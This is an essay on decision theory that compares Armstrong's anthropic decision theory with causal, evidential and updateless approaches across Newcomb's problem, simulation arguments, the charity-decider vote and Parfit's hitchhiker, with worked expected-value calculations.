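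An ADT agent finds no relevant decision linked with hers, because the gene doesn't make decisions and other carriers' decisions about smoking can't give her the gene or remove it. Some of those carriers may think much as she does, but even a proven link with all of them wouldn't affect her payoff. She therefore uses the same probability of having the gene for both options, and smokes.

This follows from either the 2011 or the 2017 definition. But if she treats the problem as outside ADT and falls back on EDT, she abstains. Few people think abstaining makes sense here, so anyone who chooses EDT as the fallback to get one-boxing has to either accept an unattractive answer about smoking or adopt Eells's argument and risk losing one-boxing too.

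Yudkowsky designed TDT to recommend taking one box, cooperating with a copy, and choosing the causal answer in the gene case. ADT gives the same three answers if Newcomb's predictor runs the player's program. If it doesn't, no choice of fallback produces all three, because EDT gives the wrong answer in the gene case and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, taken from Weiner, helps separate links from uncertainty about who one is. Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots who look and feel human, and most of them don't know they are robots. Robots have rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue. Every robot in this position decides to jump, while nearly all humans decide not to. Jumping would be excellent evidence that you are a robot and will survive, so an evidential theorist may be tempted to jump.

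ADT gives you no special reason to jump, even though not knowing which kind of being you are makes this look like an anthropic problem. Linking your decision with the other robots' decisions would achieve nothing, because their decisions don't affect whether you have rockets in your heels. You should jump only if the chance that you are a robot, estimated without treating the jump as evidence, is high enough to justify the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the two numbered copies had a relevant link even though each knew which copy she was.

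A problem can also contain both a predictor and a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's decision. *ACDT* discusses "XOR blackmail", in which a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She then gets a letter from an honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He says he sent it because either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay.

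An evidential theorist pays, since paying is proof that the house is sound. According to *ACDT*, her mistake is to act as if her decision could affect the termites. Someone who pays will get the letter whenever the house is sound and lose $1,000 each time, while someone who refuses will get it only when there are termites and lose nothing by refusing. Their houses are equally likely to be infested. An ADT agent who compares these two plans refuses, even if the predictor forecasts her answer by running her program, because her answer affects when she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

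### Sameness and strength of correlation

Nozick asked one-boxers why it is right to reject the dominant act in Newcomb's problem but take it in the gene cases. Most two-boxers reply that there is no relevant difference, and Gibbard and Harper wrote that the problems have the same structure. Someone who accepts ADT's definitions can identify a relevant difference if the predictor runs her program, because a second agent is then making her decision and the contents of the box depend on what that agent decides. The gene case has no such agent, however closely the gene is correlated with her choice.

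The difference is easier to see if ADT no longer requires proof. Armstrong postponed this step in 2017 because agents who differ may have to negotiate, but a player and an exact copy who both want the player to win have nothing to negotiate. Suppose she gives probability λ to the predictor's having run her exact program, with no errors afterwards. If he didn't, the million is there with some probability q that she treats as independent of her choice. Then:

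- One box: λ × $1,000,000 + (1 − λ) × q × $1,000,000.
- Two boxes: λ × $1,000 + (1 − λ) × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

Taking one box is worth $1,000,000λ − $1,000 more than taking both, so she takes one box whenever λ is above 0.001. This solves the problem of the faulty machine, because a 99% chance of a correct run is far above that threshold.

It also means that a poor predictor can give her a better reason to take one box than an excellent one. Suppose a predictor runs the program of one player in a hundred, chosen at random, and tosses a coin for everyone else. He is right only 50.5% of the time. The ADT agent sets λ at 0.01 and q at 0.5, values one box at $505,000 and two at $496,000, and so takes one box. Against the psychologist, who is right 99% of the time but never runs anyone's program, she sets λ at 0 and takes both boxes. In both games, an evidential theorist takes one box and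 a causal theorist takes two.

These results depend on reading λ as the probability of a link. If λ were the probability of a match, it would be 99% for both the psychologist and the gene, and the ADT agent would have to give up smoking. Anyone who extends ADT to uncertain links therefore has to keep Armstrong's distinction between links and coincidences, or the theory becomes a version of EDT.

His banknote example suggests why the distinction might matter. If the player reasoned her way to a different choice, her copy would too, because it follows the same reasoning. The psychologist bases his forecast on traits she had before she began to think about the boxes, so the forecast would stay the same even if she reasoned her way to a choice that was out of character. An ADT agent can therefore cooperate with her copy and still take both boxes from the psychologist, even though her choice reliably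 matches both the copy's choice and the forecast, and causes neither.

The contrast is less clear if the psychologist predicts her choice by working through her reasoning himself. He might follow every important step without reproducing her whole mind. Armstrong's definitions do not specify how much of her reasoning he must reproduce for his conclusion to count as a second instance of her decision.

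## Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a simulation

The earlier verdicts for a predictor who runs the player's program were based on the assumption that she is sure she isn't the simulated copy. If she isn't sure, she doesn't know which of two observers she is, and Newcomb's problem becomes anthropic. A causal agent may then have an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, thinking it was new. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Radford Neal for the same idea, along with work by Jessica Taylor (2016) and by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). A mathematics student also rediscovered it in a LessWrong post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, and Neal pointed out the earlier versions in a reply.

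### A causal reason to take one box

The predictor scans the player and runs a simulation of her. The simulated player sees two boxes and is falsely told that the predictor has already made his forecast. He then fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on what she chooses. The real player faces the boxes only after this. The simulated choice comes before the forecast and causes it, so nothing has to work backwards in time.

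Let q now stand for the player's credence that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box instead of two puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. So a causal agent takes one box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which means when q is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either player, one box is worth $499,500 more to her than two.

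That difference doesn't depend on what she expects the other player to do. The LessWrong post has her treat the other player's choice as a coin toss if she is the simulation, and the contents of the box as a coin toss if she is real. On those assumptions, taking one box is worth $750,250 and taking two is worth $250,750. Other assumptions would change both figures by the same amount. Neal points out in his replies to the post that she never has to use the fact that the two players will choose alike. He says she can treat them as two people making separate decisions. Her uncertainty about which player she is needn't trouble a causal theorist either, since someone might know that she is descended from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

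Suppose the predictor simulates the player only with probability λ, and otherwise fills the box without regard to what she will do. A thirder expects λ simulated players for every real one, so her credence q that she is simulated is λ/(1 + λ). This is above 1/1,001 exactly when λ is above 0.001, the same threshold found earlier for an ADT agent who is unsure whether the predictor ran her program. A halfer's q is only λ/2, which is above 1/1,001 only when λ is above about 0.002. Causal thirders and ADT agents therefore agree here, as they did on Beauty's bets for a cause.

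### Whose money counts

The calculation treats money that someone else will collect as the simulated player's own. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player finds when she opens the box, and another suggested that the predictor might end the simulation once he has seen her choice. If he does, a simulated player who cares only about her own winnings gets nothing whichever choice she makes. The million then no longer affects the calculation, and a selfish causal agent takes both boxes at any q below 1.

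Aaronson told a reader that the player's goal is, by assumption, to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns. The LessWrong post is more tentative and notes that the argument may fail here. A player who intends to give the money to charity easily meets the condition, because she wants the charity to have the million whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Even a little concern for the real player is enough. At q = 1/2, the simulated player need only value a dollar for the real player more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

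A two-boxer can still object that the player in the usual story has no such concern. She wants money for herself, and she knows that the prediction has already been made, whereas in the simulation case it may still be under way. The two-boxer can accept that she should take one box in the simulation case but say that it is a different problem.

ADT doesn't need this condition. Suppose a selfish ADT agent initially considers herself equally likely to turn out to be the real player or the simulated one. If she is the real one, the simulated player's linked choice has already determined what is in the opaque box. She therefore expects $500,000 from a policy of taking one box and $500 from a policy of taking both. The causal agent can't reason this way, because at any one time she counts only the effects of the choice she is making.

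### Beliefs that support the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the argument extends, that is, whether reasonable beliefs about who one is can bring CDT into line with the *ex ante* best policy across Newcomb-style problems in general. They evaluate policies evidentially, calculating what the agent should expect given that she follows a policy and leaving open how other things in the world come to match it.

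A *dependant* is anything that depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. A *dependence function* gives the probability that a dependant takes each action, for every policy the agent might follow. The agent divides her credence among the points in the problem where an action occurs, including points where a dependant acts. At each point she considers changing only the action there, assuming she keeps to her policy everywhere else. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else.

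Their simplest extension is to a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. He could achieve this by tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating the player on tails. Before the coin toss, the expected payoff is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. The problem now has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since the player chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer, who gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and a thirder, who gives herself a 1/3 chance, both take one box.

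A dependant can also match the agent in more complicated ways. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank and face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she has to choose on two separate wakings. If she defects on either, it counts as defecting. Dorothea gets 2 if both defect, loses 2 by cooperating, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

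F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This ranges from 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect to 5/6 when she is certain to cooperate. Her average payoff, calculated beforehand, is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

The same function describes a Theodora who runs three simulations of Dorothea on each waking, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. So Dorothea can think of herself as one of seven choosers, six simulated and one real. Generalised thirding gives her credence 6/7 that she is a simulation.

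If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations in her group disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, with probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. The gain from cooperating as a simulation is therefore 3 × ⅔ × 2p(1 − p) × F(p), or 4p(1 − p)F(p). Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

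(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88, and negative when p is 0 or 1. Dorothea has no reason to change her policy at the first two values, or if she is certain to defect.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Average payoff, judged beforehand | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

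The list includes both the best policy and the worst policy of all, at 0.36. With these beliefs a causal agent may follow the best policy, but nothing in CDT makes her prefer it to the other two. CDT had the same defect in the coordination game between two copies.

Cooper and colleagues also work out when this kind of modelling is possible. A fixed number of simulated choices can produce a dependant's behaviour exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. A dependant who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) fails this test, because he must always defect when p is 0 and always cooperate when p is 1/2. If he worked from a sample of the agent's choices, the sample would sometimes contain only defections at p = 1/2, and he would then have to defect, as he does at p = 0.

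For functions like this one, they use beliefs that only have to be right about the effects of small changes in policy. Such beliefs exist whenever the dependence function is differentiable (roughly, when it has no jumps or corners). They call the most general version "generalised generalised thirding". It weights the agent's credence in being a dependant by how strongly the dependant responds to her policy, and it applies even if no one has run a simulation. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its *ex ante* value. The *ex ante* best policy always meets this condition.

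### Where the method breaks down

Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems whose dependence function has sudden jumps, no acceptable beliefs make the best policy ratifiable. They call an agent's beliefs acceptable if she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, believes that her act makes the copy's matching act more likely, and gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Nozick's predictor also produces a jump, because he leaves out the million if he foresees a random choice. The box is certain to be full if the player is certain to take only that box, and certain to be empty if there is any chance she takes both. But in this case an even credence in being a simulation still supports taking one box.

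In their other counterexample, which has no jumps, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or refuse both. A predictor has already simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation refused both, he chose a box for the $3 at random. When the agent and her simulation can toss separate coins, she should pick a box at random, since she finds the $3 half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents. But if any randomising comes out the same for both, she never finds the $3, and the best policy is to refuse both boxes.

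But a causal agent can't settle on refusing. If she expects to refuse and is the real player, each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying one has an expected value of 50 cents. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference, because the real player will refuse anyway. So she prefers to buy if she gives any credence to being real. Expecting to buy wouldn't make her prefer refusing either, because the box the simulation is less likely to take would still look profitable.

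An ADT agent instead refuses to buy. The two players' choices are linked, so she compares both buying the same box, which loses $1, with both refusing, which loses nothing. A causal agent who thinks she may be a simulation therefore doesn't always act like an ADT agent, whatever else she believes.

### Could the player be a simulation?

Aaronson argues that a perfectly reliable predictor must simulate the player, though one who relies on interviews or statistics doesn't seem to need to. The player could base her choice on anything in her mind. He imagines someone who remembers a camp counsellor scolding him for hiding candy bars, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor who can always foresee such choices must be able to foresee everything else about the player. Aaronson also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict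 your behaviour, so by definition such a predictor contains a copy of you.

One of his readers answered that the predictor has to forecast only the choice of box, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another doubted that people can base their choices on just anything they remember. The argument also assumes near-perfect accuracy. If a predictor is 99% accurate and takes most people at their word, a player can reasonably think that he isn't simulating her. A small chance that he is would be enough reason for her to take one box, but it has to be more than one in a thousand.

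The first reader also raised a worry that is harder to dismiss. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could skip the simulation and check only whether the player knew and accepted the solution. She would then have no reason to think she was a simulation, and a causal agent would go back to taking both boxes. So the argument can't be both the predictor's evidence that she will take one box and her reason for taking it, unless he also runs the simulation.

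Some simulations might be too crude to be conscious or to have beliefs. If the player were certain that the predictor's simulation was one of these, she could infer from her own experience that she was real, and a causal agent would take both boxes. If the simulation predicted this correctly, she would find the closed box empty. But such certainty would be hard to justify. Suppose she knows that the predictor runs a simulation and gives probability c to its being conscious. If she is a thirder who cares about the real player's winnings, she takes one box whenever c is above 0.001, by the same calculation as for λ.

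To avoid relying on consciousness, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. She could then treat a forecast that is certain to match her choice like an exact copy of herself. The argument still applies to every sufficiently accurate predictor, but her credence no longer seems to be about a fact, because someone who knows that a forecast is a line in a psychologist's notebook doesn't wonder whether she is that line.

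Their treatment of what agents observe has a similar drawback. Twins who wear differently coloured shoes know which twin they are, so causal agents with ordinary beliefs defect even if their choices are sure to match. They cooperate only if each twin gives some credence to being the other, even though she can see from her shoes that she isn't.

The credences aren't unique either. Suppose we model the predictor in Newcomb's problem as running 100 simulations and ignoring 99 of them. The player's credence in being a simulation rises from 1/2 to 100/101, and the expected advantage of taking one box falls from $499,500 to about $9,900. She still takes one box, because she is still equally likely to be the real player or the one simulation the predictor uses. The extra simulations change nothing she could observe, so it is hard to see what would make one of these credences correct. Cooper and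 colleagues present the beliefs as a way to justify good policies, and acknowledge that infinitely many sets of beliefs would work.

The argument can go wrong when no simulation has to exist, as in the gene case. Their definition of a dependant does not exclude genes. If the agent's policy is evidence about whether she has the smoking gene, she can model the gene as sampling one of her choices and matching it 99% of the time. She then gives herself an even chance of being the sampled chooser, and abstaining is worth 0.5 × $980,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500 more than smoking. This is half the evidential theorist's figure of $979,000, but it leads to the same choice. A causal theorist who wants to keep smoking should therefore use the argument only where she thinks someone may really have simulated her.

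### The predictor's method and the scope of ADT

If the argument requires a real simulation, two predictors with the same boxes and the same track record can present different kinds of problem, and the player might not be able to tell which predictor she faces. If one simulates her, she doesn't know whether she is the real player or the simulation, so the problem is anthropic and ADT applies, even within the limits Armstrong set in 2017. If the other only interviews her, classical decision theory applies.

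Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also argue that the familiar story leaves open how the choice and the prediction are probabilistically related, and that the recommendations to take one box and to take two assume different relations. For ADT, the relevant detail is more specific: whether the prediction comes from someone who might be the agent.

Usually the player won't know whether the predictor runs a simulation. But any chance of a simulation makes the problem anthropic, so ADT applies unless she can rule one out completely. On the probabilistic extension used earlier, she takes one box if λ is above 0.001 and two boxes if it is below.

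With CDT as the fallback, the exact boundary between anthropic and non-anthropic problems matters little, because the player takes both boxes whether λ is zero or tiny. EDT is a much more awkward fallback. Suppose the predictor is the psychologist, who is right 99% of the time. If the player is certain that he simulates no one, the problem isn't anthropic and EDT recommends taking one box. If she comes to think there is one chance in two thousand that he simulates someone, ADT applies and she switches to two. If she raises that to one chance in five hundred, she switches back to one. A slight suspicion that she is being simulated would thus be a reason to take both boxes, although the usual argument from simulation is for taking one.

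## A group vote with no copies

If a slight chance of being a copy can change what a player should do with Newcomb's boxes, it matters whether copying calls for a special kind of reasoning. In 2009 Yudkowsky posted a puzzle on LessWrong that seemed to show it does. A reader called Psy-Kosh replied with a version of the puzzle that had no copies or amnesia, and the same problem arose.

### Green rooms and green marbles

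In Yudkowsky's puzzle, an experimenter makes twenty copies of you and assigns them to rooms by what amounts to a fair coin toss. On heads, he puts eighteen in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, he reverses the numbers. He then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all say yes. You care about all your copies equally.

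If they say yes, the copies together gain $12 on heads and lose $52 on tails. Before the toss, that is an average loss of $20, so you would want them to refuse. But a copy who wakes in a green room and treats the colour as evidence thinks heads is 90% likely. For her, saying yes is worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so she agrees.

Yudkowsky showed that the conflict doesn't depend on how people feel about their copies. An agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible faces it too, if a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. He argued that agents who foresaw the conflict would change themselves to stop updating on anthropic evidence. But he was uneasy about this, because without such evidence he saw no good way to rule out that we are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of disordered matter and have false memories.

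Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people, who can agree on a strategy beforehand. One bucket holds eighteen green marbles and two red, and the other holds two green and eighteen red. A coin flip determines which bucket they use. Each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it, and everyone who drew green votes on the same offer. Anyone with a green marble should be 90% confident that it came from the mostly green bucket, and the two calculations again give −$20 and $5.60.

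A marble's colour is ordinary evidence, so Psy-Kosh concluded that if the puzzle was an argument against anthropic updating, it was also an argument against Bayesian updating in general. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had turned the puzzle into a non-anthropic problem.

### Ten people and a charity

The best-known version is a simplification posted later on the forum. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and the organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks one person at random to be a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation.

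| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | Impossible | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan to say yea is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. Saying nay guarantees $700, so it is the better plan.

Suppose Ann, one of the ten, learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was one in ten on heads and nine in ten on tails, so by Bayes' theorem her probability of tails rises to 90%. Yea now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 for nay. Every decider can do the same calculation, and there is always at least one decider, so the group knows in advance that somebody will have this reason to abandon the plan.

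In the forum version, readers must find the mistake in the second calculation, and merely naming a theory that recommends nay doesn't count. Several replies pointed to the games in which Ann has no vote. Imagine twenty games, ten with heads and ten with tails. On average, Ann is a decider in one of the heads games and nine of the tails games. In those ten, yea raises $9,100 and nay raises $7,000. Of the other ten games, nine are heads and one is tails, so yea raises $1,900 and nay still raises $7,000. Over all twenty games, yea raises $11,000 and nay raises $14,000.

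If the deciders all reason alike and Ann says yea in her ten games, other people will say yea in the rest for the same reason. Her figure of $910 is the correct average for the games in which she votes, but it leaves out what the same reasoning costs the charity in the other games.

Ann is right to assign 90% to tails, and she should use that probability if someone offers her a private bet on the coin, even while voting nay. It would also lead her to the right vote if the organiser paid each decider the sum in the table and gave nothing to charity. Armstrong and a reader worked through this selfish version in a forum discussion. Before the toss, a policy of yea is worth $455 to each person and a policy of nay $350. After someone learns that she is a decider, the values are $910 and $700, so yea is better at both times. The selfish version differs from the original because nine people are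 each paid on tails, whereas the charity is paid only once however many people vote.

### How a causal theorist votes

A causal theorist accepts the 90% probability of tails but holds the other deciders' votes fixed. If she expects them all to say yea, her own yea is worth $910, while nay is worth only $70 because it would bring $700 on heads and nothing on tails. If she expects them all to say nay, nay is worth $700 and yea only $10. Both unanimous votes are therefore stable, since no decider gains by changing only her own vote.

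What she does without an agreement depends on how she pictures the others. Suppose she thinks that each of them says yea with probability s, independently of the rest. Then:

- Yea: 10 + 900s⁸ dollars.
- Nay: 70 + 630(1 − s)⁸ dollars.

Yea is better only when s is above about 0.71. If she treats the other votes as coin tosses, she values yea at about $13.50 and nay at about $72.50, so she says nay. If she instead thinks the others will all vote the same way, with an even chance of yea or nay, yea is worth $460 and nay $385, so she says yea.

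A third stable policy is for every decider to say yea with a probability of about 71%. Nobody gains by changing her own vote, but the donation averages only about $160, the lowest average for any shared probability. CDT allows both the best and the worst of these policies, as it did for the two copies choosing between A and B.

Causal agents can solve the problem by meeting beforehand, although a meeting wouldn't have helped them in the prisoner's dilemma. Once they have agreed on nay and expect one another to keep to it, a decider who switched to yea would reduce the expected donation from $700 to $10, so they don't need a binding promise. One reader compared this to meeting a friend at a pizzeria. Even if you notice a better one on the way, you go to the one you agreed on because your friend will be there.

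The causal theorist can therefore say that the puzzle doesn't arise for her. The figures of $910 for yea and $700 for nay depend on the assumption that the other deciders will switch whenever Ann does, and a causal theorist doesn't take that into account when she decides. Her defence is weaker if the group has somehow come to expect yea. Under CDT, no decider then has a reason to change her vote, and the charity receives $150 less on average than it could.

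If Ann is an evidential theorist, she does treat her vote as evidence of how the others will vote. If she is confident that their votes will match hers, she compares $910 with $700 and votes yea. Evidential theorists go wrong in the same way in Conitzer's coloured rooms example.

### Which probability ADT uses

ADT's verdict must be derived from Armstrong's definitions. Under the 2011 version, the deciders' votes appear to be linked if all the deciders are ADT agents. They needn't be copies, because module N can also link people who differ. All ten want the charity to receive as much as possible, and every decider has the same evidence about the coin. An ADT decider therefore compares a unanimous yea with a unanimous nay.

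She still needs a probability for tails. If it is ½, yea is worth $550 and she says nay. But Armstrong has her update on ordinary evidence, and being told that she is a decider seems to be ordinary evidence. Updating on it raises her probability of tails to 90%. On the most direct reading of the 2011 rule, she then says yea, as the evidential theorist does.

Armstrong's treatment of another puzzle supports this reading. Adam and Eve, the first two humans, have an even chance of producing trillions of trillions of descendants. Armstrong imagines that everyone is selfish and begins life fully rational but not knowing who they are. One coupon pays Adam and Eve £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 if they do. Before people learn who they are, they value the first coupon vastly more, because they can be sure of being Adam or Eve only if there are no descendants. Once Adam and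 Eve learn who they are, they value the two coupons equally. Armstrong allows this change of mind unless they have precommitted.

If Ann may do the same, she needs a precommitment to keep her voting nay. The 2011 theory allows precommitments, so ten ADT agents who met beforehand could bind themselves to the better plan. The parallel with Adam and Eve is imperfect, though, because they are selfish. Learning who they are changes which outcomes they want, whereas Ann wants the same thing for the charity throughout.

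Armstrong's axioms suggest that she shouldn't need to bind herself. They describe agents as controlling *conditional* decisions, such as "if I learn that I am a decider, I will say nay". All ten people could settle on that instruction before the toss, when heads and tails are equally likely. If the group expected its deciders to say yea, changing their instruction to nay would be worth up to $150 to the charity, which would violate the 2011 axiom about consistency over time.

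So the 2011 text gives two answers, depending on whether "decision" means Ann's vote now or her rule for voting. The coloured rooms raised the same difficulty, but Beauty had lost her memory there, whereas Ann remembers everything and knows who she is.

### Restoring the first answer

An updateless agent says nay without precommitting. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, such an agent considers every game in which her program receives the input "you are a decider". These include both heads and tails games at their original odds, so yea is worth $550 and nay $700. Dai answered Yudkowsky's worry about Boltzmann brains by saying that an updateless agent doesn't conclude that she is or isn't one, but can see that almost all the good she can do is near ordinary brains.

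The forum post *SUDT*, which sets out a simple mathematical model of updateless choice, describes a case with much higher stakes. A coin has one chance in a thousand of landing heads. If it lands heads, a powerful being questions all of a million people, and humanity survives only if they all answer H. If it lands tails, the being questions just one of them, chosen at random, and humanity survives only if that person answers T.

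If everyone plans to answer T, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving. But anyone who is questioned should think heads is about a thousand times more likely than tails, because on tails the being would almost certainly have picked someone else. If people act on that belief, they answer H and humanity's chance of surviving is 0.1%. *SUDT* accepts the belief about how the coin probably landed, but denies that a person should use the same odds to calculate expected utility when other people's choices are linked with hers.

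This verdict depends on what the agents value. If Ann gave no weight to what the charity receives in games where she has no vote, comparing whole policies would lead her back to yea, with the same figures of $455 and $350 as in the selfish version. A reader raised a similar objection to *SUDT*, and its author replied that it would be odd to adopt such values just to reproduce the effect of updating. That seems right for the ten voters, who want the charity to have the money whoever votes.

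Armstrong replied on the forum that selfless agents who coordinate their decisions and make precommitments will do what UDT recommends. The reader he was answering complained that this reproduced the right answer without explaining why the other one was wrong. Armstrong tentatively suggested that standard decision theory has no way to handle identical agents and common policies.

Another proposal keeps the updated probability but divides the credit for the result. Yudkowsky, who disliked the idea, reported that Nick Bostrom had suggested it for the version with copies. If each of nine deciders is responsible for a ninth of the donation, Ann values yea at 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay at 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so she says nay. The division works because it exactly cancels her update. She is nine times as likely to be a decider if the coin lands tails, but she then gets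 a ninth of the credit.

In 2011, Armstrong discussed a unanimous vote among Beauty's copies and described divided responsibility as the causal position. That description doesn't fit this vote well. If the other eight deciders say yea, Ann's answer determines whether the donation is $1,000 or nothing, so a causal theorist would credit her with all of it.

Dividing by nine makes more sense if the organiser picks one decider at random and counts only that vote. When the deciders all vote alike, the charity gets the same amount as before. But Ann's vote is now certain to count on heads and has only a one-in-nine chance of counting on tails. If her vote counts, heads and tails are equally likely, and she should say nay whatever she expects the others to do. A causal theorist can reach this answer without linking any decisions or giving up Bayes' theorem, but not under the unanimity rule, because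 there every decider's vote can change the outcome.

### Whether the vote is anthropic

Some readers denied that Psy-Kosh had removed the anthropic element. One argued that someone who learns she isn't a decider might as well not exist for the purposes of decision theory, because there is no advice to give her. But she still exists and cares how much the charity gets, and saying yea is a bad policy because of the games in which she has no vote. Another reader thought that anthropic problems had always been about finding where else the same decision was being made, and had little to do with consciousness or existence. That definition makes the group vote anthropic, but it also makes Newcomb's problem anthropic when the predictor runs the player's program, even if the player is sure she isn't the simulation.

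The narrower definition, on which an agent doesn't know which observer she is or how many observers like her exist, is hard to apply because it depends on what "observers like her" means. Ann knows who she is and that there are ten people in the game, but she doesn't know how many of them are deciders. If the phrase means people with the same evidence, the vote counts as anthropic, and so does the situation of anyone who gets a letter without knowing how many others received one.

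The 2017 theory's recommendation depends on whether the vote counts as anthropic. If it does, Armstrong can apply his principle of consistency over time, and Ann sticks with nay. If it doesn't, because no one is copied, he falls back on classical decision theory. Under CDT, Ann then votes however she expects the others to vote. Under EDT, she votes yea, and the charity loses an average of $150 a game.

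## Promises and choices made after seeing the evidence

In the group vote, acting on a true report cost the charity money because other people were acting on the same kind of report. An agent on her own can also learn something true, respond to it sensibly, and do worse than someone who would have ignored it. Such cases test ADT because an agent following the 2011 rule updates on ordinary evidence but not on her own existence, whereas an updateless agent updates on neither.

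### The hitchhiker's promise

In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert with no money on her. A driver stops, and he can always tell whether people will keep their word. He will take her to town only if she is going to pay him once they arrive. Suppose he wants $100, and being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her.

Once she is in town, paying can't make her any safer, so a causal theorist keeps her money. An evidential theorist keeps hers too, because she already knows that she got the ride and paying would give her no new evidence about it. The driver foresees this and leaves both of them in the desert. An updateless agent compares the policy of paying, worth $999,900, with the policy of refusing, worth nothing. She chooses to pay, so the driver gives her the ride.

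If an ADT agent applied the 2011 rule in town, she would refuse to pay, because she has updated on being there and no other agent's decision is linked with hers. Armstrong avoids this result by counting precommitments as decisions. The hitchhiker can then commit to paying while still in the desert, and she does so because it gets her the ride.

The hitchhiker has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because the driver responds to what he sees in her, so CDT recommends the same commitment. She therefore gets rescued under the clause about precommitments, but the clause doesn't distinguish ADT from CDT if followers of both theories can commit themselves.

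Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things that ability can mean. An agent might have an extra option that leads to the same outcome as carrying out the plan, such as signing a contract that makes breaking her word too expensive. Or she might have the resolve to do whatever she has planned. Meacham points out that resolve doesn't help someone who always follows a given decision theory. If the theory requires her to keep the $100 when she gets to town, she can't carry out a plan to pay without abandoning the theory.

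Armstrong seems to have both meanings in mind when he defends his 2017 principle of consistency over time. He mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public promise and rewriting one's own motives, but also just deciding to be consistent and making the effort. An ADT agent can rely on effort alone only if ADT tells her to pay on arrival, and the 2011 rule doesn't appear to do that. If it doesn't, she needs a contract as much as a causal theorist does.

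One of Armstrong's readers suggested a variant in which the driver decides before the hitchhiker exists. He might study the plans for a person whom an incubator will later create in the desert, and send a driverless car only if the plans show that she will pay. By the time she exists, the car is either on its way or not, and no commitment of hers can change that. The reader thought that ADT's precommitments probably wouldn't cover this case, though he considered the difference from UDT minor.

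An updateless agent still pays. Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details gives an ADT agent some reason to pay too, because its earlier self would have planned to pay if it could have planned ahead. But the principle applies only to anthropic problems, and this is not one, because the hitchhiker knows who she is and that there is only one of her.

### Two transparent boxes

Meacham reports a version of Newcomb's problem by Gibbard and Harper in which the player can see into both boxes. A nearly infallible predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if he expects her to take that box alone. The game excludes anyone who would take both boxes if the first were full and only the first if it were empty, because no prediction about such a player could be accurate. If a player would take only the first box when it is full and both when it is empty, either prediction would come true,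 so the predictor leaves the first box empty to save money.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, as before, and this time EDT does too. Once the player can see the million, its probability is 1 whichever act she considers, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both is also worth $1,000 more if she can see that the box is empty.

With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take both boxes whatever they see average $11,000, while people who always take only the first average $990,000. An updateless agent compares these policies before taking account of what is in the first box, so she takes only that box. If it is full, she gives up a certain $1,000. If the predictor has made a mistake and it is empty, she gets nothing. If the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing the million, she can avoid this second loss by taking both boxes when the first is empty, which raises her average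 by $10.

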